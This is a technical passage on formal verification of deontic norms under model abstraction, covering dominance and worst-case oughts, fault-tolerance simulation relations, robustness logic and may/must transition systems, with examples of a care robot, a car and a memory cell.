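The general remedy is to record which options certainly exist. In *Preservation of Policy Adherence under Refinement*, Solhaug and Stølen do this with a specification that lists the alternatives a system must offer, each with its own set of acceptable runs. Each of their rules has a trigger and a body. Once the trigger has occurred, an obligation requires every continuation to contain the body, a prohibition requires that none does, and a permission requires the system to offer the body as an alternative. Later versions of the specification may narrow the runs within an alternative but may not remove the alternative, so they preserve adherence to a fixed set of permissions.

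Under their definitions as printed, a later version may reject every run in an alternative, and the empty alternative still counts as offering the permitted behaviour, because the requirement that all its runs contain the body is trivially met when there are no runs. To close this gap, the designer should also require each alternative to keep at least one run.

Model checkers can use a similar idea. *Variability Abstraction and Refinement for Game-based Lifted Model Checking of full CTL* (2019) uses a model with two kinds of transition, those that certainly exist and those that may exist, because only a transition that certainly exists can establish that a property holds "on some next step".

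### The least bad worst case

Suppose a robot has to fetch medicine at night. It can go through the bedroom, which breaks a minor rule (rank 1), or along the hall, which breaks none (rank 0). The norm requires the action with the least bad worst case. The abstraction merges the hall at night with the hall on afternoons when children play there, which adds a spurious rank 2 outcome in which the robot runs into a child.

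| Action | Worst rank in reality | Worst rank in the abstract model |
|---|---|---|
| Through the bedroom | 1 | 1 |
| Along the hall | 0 | 2 |

A robot that goes through the bedroom follows the norm in the abstract model but breaks it in reality. The abstraction leaves the chosen action unchanged but makes the alternative look worse than it is, so the proof is false.

Spurious outcomes can raise an action's worst rank but never lower it, so the abstract model gives an upper bound on each action's worst rank. This is enough to show that the bedroom route never leads to anything worse than rank 1. To show that it is the best choice, the designer also needs a lower bound on how bad the other actions are, and an over-approximating abstraction doesn't provide one.

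*Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games* (2024) uses two abstract games to bound the set of states from which the system can win the real game. The winning states in the first include all of these and perhaps others, while those in the second include only states from this set. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* gets such pairs by changing who picks the outcome when the abstract model allows several. An agent's win in the abstract game also holds in the real game if the opponent picks, and its loss does if the agent picks.

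For the medicine, the designer would let the environment pick the outcome of the bedroom route and check that the rank never exceeds 1. They would then let the robot pick the outcome of the hall route and check that the robot still can't get below rank 1. The second check fails because one outcome has rank 0, so the designer avoids a false proof.

Dennis and colleagues' aircraft avoids this problem because the agent's beliefs about its plans turn the comparison into a condition on a single state. Merged states must keep the label, as they must for any violation atom.

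### Dominance oughts

The dominance ought, which covers whatever every optimal action guarantees, also compares actions, so spurious histories cause trouble here too, though less than in the medicine example.

Take a single agent, a car that can stay in its lane or change lanes, and let A be "the car stays in its lane". The abstraction merges the present stretch of road with another one:

| Real values | Spurious addition | Ought the car to stay in its lane? |
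|---|---|---|
| stay 3, change 3 | staying can also lead to a history worth 4 | in reality no, in the abstract model yes |
| stay 5, change 3 | staying can also lead to a history worth 2 | in reality yes, in the abstract model no |
| stay 5, change 3 | a new action, pulling into a lay-by, worth 6 | in reality yes, in the abstract model no |

In the first row, the two actions tie, so both are optimal. Changing lanes doesn't guarantee A, so A is not obligatory. The other stretch has a junction where the slow car ahead turns off, which adds a history of value 4 on which A also holds. Staying in the lane now dominates, because it is at least as good as changing lanes in every case and better in one. The car therefore acquires an obligation that it doesn't have in reality.

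A spurious obligation can arise in this way only if the spurious histories break a tie. The proof assumes that the abstract model has the same actions as the real one, that each abstract action includes all the histories of the real action and possibly more, and that the real histories keep their values and labels. It also assumes that A is a condition on a single history. "The car deliberately sees to it that p" is not such a condition, because it requires p to be false on some other history.

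Suppose A is obligatory in the abstract model but not in the real one. Then some action K is optimal in the real model and has a history on which A is false. Its abstract version, K⁺, also includes this history. Every optimal action in the abstract model guarantees A, so K⁺ is not optimal there, and some action L⁺ dominates it. Therefore, no history in K⁺ has a higher value than any history in L⁺.

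The real actions K and L contain only some of these histories, so no history in K has a higher value than any history in L. If any history in L had a higher value than some history in K, L would dominate K, which is impossible because K is optimal. All the histories in K and L therefore have the same value, v. The abstraction breaks this tie by adding a spurious history with a value above v to L⁺ or one with a value below v to K⁺. With several agents, the argument applies separately to each combination of the others' actions, provided the abstraction keeps those actions too.

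Dominance does better than the worst-case rule because it compares every history of one action with every history of the other, so adding histories makes the condition harder to meet, except when a tie was the only obstacle. An expected-value ought can reverse even without a tie. If staying is worth 3 and changing lanes is worth 4, a spurious outcome of staying worth 10 with a probability of one half raises the expected value of staying to 6.5 and reverses the obligation.

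The exception matters little when values are finely graded, because two actions will rarely have exactly the same value on all their histories. It matters more when runs are worth 1 if they comply with the norms and 0 if they don't. Any two actions that guarantee compliance are then tied, and a spurious violation after one of them can make the other obligatory. Rounding can also create or remove ties, so the abstraction should not merge steps with different weights.

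Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's definition of dominance allows the first row of the table, but their model-checking algorithm discards an action only if its whole range of values lies below another's. This stricter test keeps both of two tied actions, and in the first row it still keeps changing lanes after the spurious history appears. More generally, spurious histories can only widen an action's range of values, so the algorithm never discards an action in the abstract model that it would keep in the real one. For a single agent, any obligation it finds in the abstract model is therefore genuine, as long as the actions, values and labels stay the same.

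The second row shows the opposite error. On the other stretch of road, the car ahead sometimes brakes for a level crossing, which adds a history worth 2. Staying no longer dominates changing lanes, so both actions are optimal and the obligation disappears. Unlike an ordinary failed proof on an abstract model, a missing obligation can do harm, because permission in this logic is the absence of an obligation to the contrary. The abstract model therefore permits the car to leave its lane, although the car has no such permission in reality. The stricter test also loses the obligation, because 3 lies within the range 2 to 5. Under the conditions above, a designer can trust obligations from the abstract model, but not permissions.

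In the third row, only the other stretch of road has a lay-by. The new action dominates both real ones, so in the abstract model the car ought to pull off the road. The real car can't do that and ought to stay in its lane. No tie is involved, and the stricter test doesn't help either. The abstraction must therefore either keep states with different available actions separate or record which actions certainly exist. *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) does the latter with a lower and an upper bound on the set of available actions.

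Admissible strategies are those that no other strategy dominates. *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* notes that the admissible strategies of an abstract game are in general incomparable with those of the real game, meaning that neither set need contain the other. The first two rows also illustrate this, as changing lanes stops being optimal in the first and becomes optimal in the second.

The paper fixes this by using both kinds of approximation. It sorts states by whether a player can force a win, can win only with the others' help, or cannot win at all, and computes an inner and an outer bound for each group. The agent may then make only moves that certainly don't worsen its position, while the other players may make any move that might not worsen theirs. If the agent can win this restricted abstract game, it has an admissible strategy in the real game that meets its objective whenever the other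 players also use admissible strategies. Such a strategy may still exist if the agent cannot win the abstract game.

### Norms by preservation

In the table, "yes" means that a proof on the abstract model is also a proof for the real system.

| Norm | Logical form | Preserved? | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | G ¬V | Yes, if a merged state has the label V whenever one of its real states does | Not needed |
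| Obligation with a deadline | G ¬V with a monitor | Yes, if the designer adds the monitor before simplifying or keeps all the atoms it reads | Not needed |
| Obligation without a deadline | G(q → F p) | Yes, but spurious loops often block the proof | A decreasing quantity, to make the proof possible |
| Contrary-to-duty rule, full or weak compliance | A condition on single runs | Yes | Not needed |
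| Permission as an exception | A condition inside a prohibition | Yes, if the exception holds in a merged state only when it holds in all its real states | Not needed |
| Permission as an open option | E(¬V U (kitchen ∧ EG ¬V)) | No, although its absence is | Steps that certainly exist |
| Permission that must stay open | The same formula inside AG | No, and neither is its absence | Both possible and certain steps |
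| Least bad worst case | A comparison between actions | No | A lower bound on how bad the alternatives are |
| Dominance ought | A holds on every history of every optimal action | Yes, except for broken ties, if actions, values and labels stay the same | The stricter test for ties, and a record of which actions certainly exist |
| Permission in STIT logic | No dominance ought to the contrary | No | Histories that certainly exist |

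## Models that mark what is normal, required or allowed

An ordinary transition system records only which steps are possible. A designer can also mark states and steps as normal or faulty, or mark which steps certainly exist. These marks let some claims carry over from one model to another, where plain over-approximation would lose them.

### Green and red states

Marek Sergot and Robert Craven's coloured transition systems classify every state and every step as green (acceptable) or red. Because steps have their own colours, a model can include both a ban on throwing objects around a building site and a requirement to finish the building by a certain date. *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions* (Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, 2023) defines obligation and prohibition on these models following Anderson and Kanger, so an action is forbidden in a state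 if every step that performs it there is red. Earlier versions required a green step from a green state to lead to a green state, but Kulicki and colleagues make this optional.

Lomuscio and Sergot, in *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, colour each agent's own states separately. Their operator means "whenever agent i functions correctly, φ holds". They warn against reading it as "φ is obligatory for i".

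The logic dCTL, which Pablo Castro and colleagues introduced in 2011, extends CTL by marking some states in its models as normal. They designed it for fault-tolerant systems, which must keep working acceptably when something goes wrong. All states not marked normal are faulty, and a step into a faulty state is a fault. Every normal state has at least one normal successor. O ψ is true at a state if ψ holds on every fault-free run from there, and P ψ is true if ψ holds on at least one such run.

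If the faulty states are those where V is true, P(F kitchen) is equivalent to the earlier formula for a permitted option, E(¬V U (kitchen ∧ EG ¬V)). The formula O(G ¬V) is then trivially true, because a fault-free run contains no violations by definition. O describes only fault-free runs, so the designer still has to show what the system does when a fault occurs.

### Three ways to survive a fault

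Demasi, Castro and colleagues (2017), in *Simulation relations for fault-tolerance*, do this by comparing two models. The ideal model describes the intended behaviour, and the real one includes faults. The designer chooses which atoms are visible, and the two models are compared only on those. There are three relations, with different guarantees:

| Relation | What may happen after a fault | What carries over |
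|---|---|---|
| Masking | Nothing visible that the ideal system could not also show | Safety and liveness |
| Nonmasking | Visible errors, as long as the system can always get back to normal | Liveness |
| Failsafe | The system may get stuck, as long as nothing visible changes any more | Safety |

Demasi (2014), in *Synthesizing Fault-Tolerant Programs from Deontic Logic Specifications*, gives the definitions and proofs in detail. A masking relation pairs ideal states with real ones under these conditions:

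- Paired states agree on the visible atoms, and every initial state of either model has a partner among the initial states of the other.
- The real system can match every normal step of the ideal one.
- The ideal system can match every normal step of the real one with a normal step.
- When the real system takes a faulty step, the ideal one can match it with a normal step or by staying where it is.

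Demasi's example is a memory cell that stores one bit. Its charge can leak, which turns a 1 into a 0. To guard against this, the real cell stores three copies of the bit. Reading returns the majority value and writes it to all three copies. The visible atoms are the last value written and the value that reading would return.

| Last value written | Stored bits | Value read | Matching ideal state |
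|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 1 | "1" |
| 0 | 000 | 0 | "0" |
| 1 | 011 | 1 | "1" |
| 1 | 001 | 0 | none |

Suppose at most one bit can leak before the next read or write. The fault takes the cell from 111 to 011. The ideal cell matches this with a read, which leaves it in state "1". From 011, reading restores 111 and writing a 0 gives 000. The ideal cell can match both steps. All the conditions hold, so the real cell masks the fault.

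If two bits can leak, the cell can reach 001. Reading then returns 0 although the last value written was 1, and no ideal state matches that. The next write corrects the cell, so the relation is nonmasking. Until that write, the cell violates the safety property "reading returns the last value written". Demasi proves that if every run contains only finitely many faults, a nonmasking system eventually satisfies such properties again and keeps satisfying them.

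A railway illustrates the failsafe relation. When the equipment that detects trains fails, every signal turns red, and all trains stop until someone intervenes. This keeps two trains from ending up on the same stretch of track, but the trains may never reach their destinations.

A care robot that stops moving whenever a sensor fails is not necessarily failsafe. If it stops in the empty bathroom and the man walks in, the visible atom *together* becomes true, which the relation does not allow. Likewise, if the man falls and the stopped robot misses the deadline for a duty, the monitor's violation atom becomes true and the check correctly fails.

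Programs can check all three relations in polynomial time. For two models with a combined n states, e steps and k visible atoms, Demasi's bound for masking is proportional to n²k + en. Nonmasking takes longer, up to n⁴ + n²k, because the program must compute which states can reach which others.

### What the guarantees leave out

The theorem for masking applies to any CTL formula φ that contains only visible atoms and no X. Replacing every A in φ with O and every E with P gives a formula that the ideal system satisfies exactly when the real system, faults included, satisfies φ. Properties that hold in the ideal system when all goes well therefore also hold in the real system, even when faults occur. The theorem considers only fair runs, on which any step that is available infinitely often is also taken infinitely often. It also assumes that the real system can always reach a state from which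 a normal step is possible.

The exclusion of X affects deadlines. A rule such as "report within two steps" can hold in the ideal system and fail in the real one, because the real system may take extra steps while the ideal one stays in the same state. A designer can avoid this by adding a monitor to both models and making its violation atom V visible. The requirement is then G ¬V, which contains no X, and the masking check fails if a fault delays the report for too long.

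In the theorem for nonmasking, "liveness" also has a narrow meaning, covering only formulas built from AF and EF with "and" and "or". The rule about falls, AG(fall → AF call), begins with AG, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Only masking guarantees that the rule is preserved, and a nonmasking relation can fail to preserve it. Suppose that in the ideal model the man never falls, so the rule holds trivially. In the real model, a fault makes him fall, but one step later he is up again and everything is back to normal. The relation between the two models is nonmasking, but the robot never calls, so the real model violates the rule.

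Masking is a better standard for component failures than for rule violations. In *Synthesizing Masking Fault-Tolerant Systems from Deontic Specifications*, Demasi, Castro and colleagues treat faults as violations of the obligations in a specification, and their program constructs a system that masks as many of them as possible. This is harmless for a memory cell, but if the visible atoms don't include data collection, a company that illegally collects personal data and deletes it before anyone notices has also masked its fault.

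The designer can prevent this by using the faulty states only for breakdowns and making V a visible atom. The ideal system never breaks a rule, so no state where V is true can have a partner there. If a masking relation exists, the robot therefore obeys its norms even when its parts fail. The relation also preserves permitted options, because E(¬V U (kitchen ∧ EG ¬V)) contains no X and masking works in both directions. The real robot can thus reach the kitchen without a violation, though it may break down on the way.

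### Obligations that withstand one more failure

dCTL distinguishes runs with faults from runs without them, but it doesn't count faults. RoCTL*, which McCabe-Dansted, French and colleagues (2013), in *Specifying Robustness*, present as an extension of CTL*, can express "even with one more failure". Its O also refers to failure-free runs. The new operator is ▲, "robustly". ▲φ is true on a run if φ holds on that run and on every deviation from it. A deviation follows the run up to some point, then takes any available step, which may be a failure, and contains no failures after that. O▲φ therefore means that φ ought to hold even if one failure occurs, and O▲▲φ that it ought to hold even if two do.

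McCabe-Dansted and colleagues use this operator for a version of Chisholm's example:

- O F help. You ought to help your neighbour at some point.
- O▲(¬F help ↔ F warn). Even if one failure occurs, you ought to warn your neighbour if and only if you are not going to help.

Without ▲, the duty to warn someone you won't help would be redundant, because you help on every failure-free run. The camera rule was redundant under full compliance for the same reason. With ▲, the duty to warn also applies to runs on which you have failed once. The logic thus expresses a contrary-to-duty obligation as one that still applies after more failures than the primary obligation does.

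For the care robot, the two norms become O G ¬together and O▲G(together → ¬filming). If the robot enters the bathroom with its camera running, a single failure breaks the second norm. If it enters with the camera off and then switches it on, that may count as two failures, a case the formula does not cover. Designers therefore have to decide which steps count as separate failures.

The logic can also be used to show that a simple policy is enough to meet a robust obligation. In one example, a cat never eats two hours in a row, and its owner may forget to fill the bowl. The owner must ensure that the bowl is full at every feeding time, even if one failure occurs. McCabe-Dansted and colleagues show that trying to fill the bowl every hour meets this obligation. If the owner forgets once after the cat has eaten, there is still an hour left to fill the bowl.

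RoCTL* can express exactly the same properties as CTL*, so a designer can translate its formulas and use existing tools. However, each ▲ nested inside another can add a further exponential to the length of the translated formula, and McCabe-Dansted and colleagues prove that no translation avoids this. The growth is non-elementary, so no fixed tower of exponentials bounds it for all formulas. This matters little to a designer who needs only "even with one failure", but it makes long chains of the operator impractical to translate.

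Dropping ▲ makes the problem much easier. Dixon and McCabe-Dansted, in *Resolution for a Temporal Logic of Robustness (Extended Version)*, study a CTL-like fragment without it. They translate its formulas into CTL with only linear growth, and deciding whether a formula can be true takes at most exponential time. The fragment can still express some contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, a communication link should stay connected, but once disconnected it should stay disconnected:

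O G connected ∧ O G AX O G(¬connected → AG ¬connected).

The AX in the middle covers every possible next step, including a failure, and the O after it states what ought to happen from then on.

Over-approximation preserves obligations built from O and ▲, provided they contain no P, no E and no negated O or ▲. Both operators require something to hold on *every* run of a certain kind. A merged state should have the failure label only if all its real states do. Otherwise, the abstract model would treat some failure-free real runs as failures and leave them unchecked. The rule for V in a prohibition is the opposite, so it is simplest to merge only states that agree on the label.

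### Steps that may exist and steps that must

Marking failures does not solve the problem of spurious steps, which can make a permitted option appear to exist when it doesn't. Larsen and Thomsen's modal transition systems do solve it. They have two kinds of step, "may" and "must", and every must step is also a may step. In an abstract model, the step from one merged state to another is

- a may step if *some* real state in the first has a step to a real state in the second;
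- a must step if *every* real state in the first has a step to a real state in the second.

*Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) treats must and may steps as a three-valued logic. A must step is true, a step that is only a may step is unknown, and any other step is false.

In the flat where the only route to the kitchen led through the occupied bathroom, the abstract steps are:

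| Abstract step | Real states that have it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| bedroom → hall | the bedroom | must |
| hall → bathroom (V) | only the west end of the hall | may |
| bathroom (V) → hall | the bathroom | must |
| hall → kitchen | only the east end of the hall | may |
| kitchen → kitchen | the kitchen | must |

The false proof that the robot could reach the kitchen without a violation relied on the step from the hall to the kitchen. If the designer allows only must steps in such proofs, that proof fails because no must step leads out of the hall.

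Now suppose a builder adds a door between the west end of the hall and the kitchen. The robot can then step into the kitchen from either end of the hall, so the abstract step from hall to kitchen becomes a must step. The run from the bedroom to the hall and then to the kitchen, where the robot stays, consists entirely of must steps between compliant states. The real robot can follow this run because it can get from the bedroom to some part of the hall, and from any part of the hall to the kitchen, and can stay there. The designer can therefore conclude that the permitted option exists without knowing which end of the hall the robot is in.

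Proving a prohibition requires the may steps instead, and G ¬V is proved if no run of may steps contains a violation. The check fails in this model because the robot may be able to enter the bathroom. If a programmer removes that step from the robot's program, the check succeeds and the route to the kitchen is unaffected. Both proofs use the same labelling, in which a merged state has the label V if any of its real states does.

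*Abstract Model Repair* (2015) states the general rule for CTL that must steps can prove that something holds on some run, while may steps can prove that it holds on every run. The roles are reversed for refuting such claims. *Abstract Family-based Model Checking using Modal Featured Transition Systems* (2018) extends the use of may and must runs to CTL*. Checking that a permission always stays open requires both kinds of step. The designer follows may steps to find every state the robot might reach, and must steps to show that a compliant route to the kitchen exists from each one.

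The method can miss options that exist. If the west end of the hall leads straight to the kitchen and the east end leads there only through a pantry, the robot can reach the kitchen from either end. But neither step out of the merged hall is a must step, so the method cannot prove this until the designer separates the two ends. A run of must steps that stops also does not prove EG ¬V, which requires a run that continues forever.

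### May and must as permitted and required

In an abstract model, "may" and "must" describe what is known about the robot's abilities, not what it is permitted or obliged to do. If both ends of the hall had a door to the bathroom, the step into the bathroom would be a must step, even though the robot is forbidden to take it while the man is there.

*A Logical Framework to Deal with Variability* (Asirelli, ter Beek and colleagues, 2010) does give the two kinds of step a deontic reading, but its modal transition system describes a family of products, such as coffee machines for several markets. A must step is a feature that every machine in the family is required to have, and a may step is one that a machine is permitted to have. For example, every machine has to offer coffee, while tea is optional. These norms apply to whoever designs the machines. They require every machine to be able to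 deliver coffee, but they don't oblige a machine to deliver any.

A product belongs to a family under the same condition that links a real system to its abstraction. The product has to match every must step of the family, and each of its own steps has to match a may step. An optional step in a product family is one the designer can include or leave out, whereas in an abstraction the system already exists and the model doesn't specify whether it can take the step.

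Asirelli and colleagues show that may and must steps alone can't express all the rules for their coffee machines. European machines accept only euros and Canadian ones only dollars, and only European machines sell cappuccino. The modal transition system permits each of these steps separately, so it also allows a machine that takes both coins and sells cappuccino. They add the missing rules as formulas. For two alternative features, the formulas require that at least one is obligatory and that the two are not both permitted.

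Their temporal logic, MHML, also lacks the usual duality between "all" and "some". "Some coffee step leads to φ" requires a must step, whereas "not every coffee step leads to ¬φ" requires only a may step. The second statement is weaker, and can be true of the family even if some machines in it have no such step.

### Rankings and values

None of these models can express that one violation is worse than another. A state is either normal or faulty, and a step either certainly exists or may exist. Kulicki and colleagues mention refining coloured systems to order states by how well they comply with the norms, but they use only two colours. RoCTL* counts failures, so a robot that films the man once counts as better than one that vacuums twice while he sleeps.

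Later work on masking also uses degrees, but they measure how well a system hides its faults, not which norm matters most. *Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* (2018) replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance between the ideal system and the real one. *A Stochastic Game Approach to Masking Fault-Tolerance* (2022) extends this distance to systems whose faults have probabilities.

May and must steps can still help with one comparison if the designer supplies the ranks separately. The worst outcome among an action's must steps provides the lower bound that over-approximation lacks. For the robot fetching medicine at night, the hall's bound is rank 0 because the spurious collision with a child is only a may step, so the false proof in favour of the bedroom fails.

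This doesn't extend to obligations based on expected value, because may and must steps have no probabilities. Dominance oughts also depend on the values of whole histories, but a must step shows only that some history continues in a certain way.
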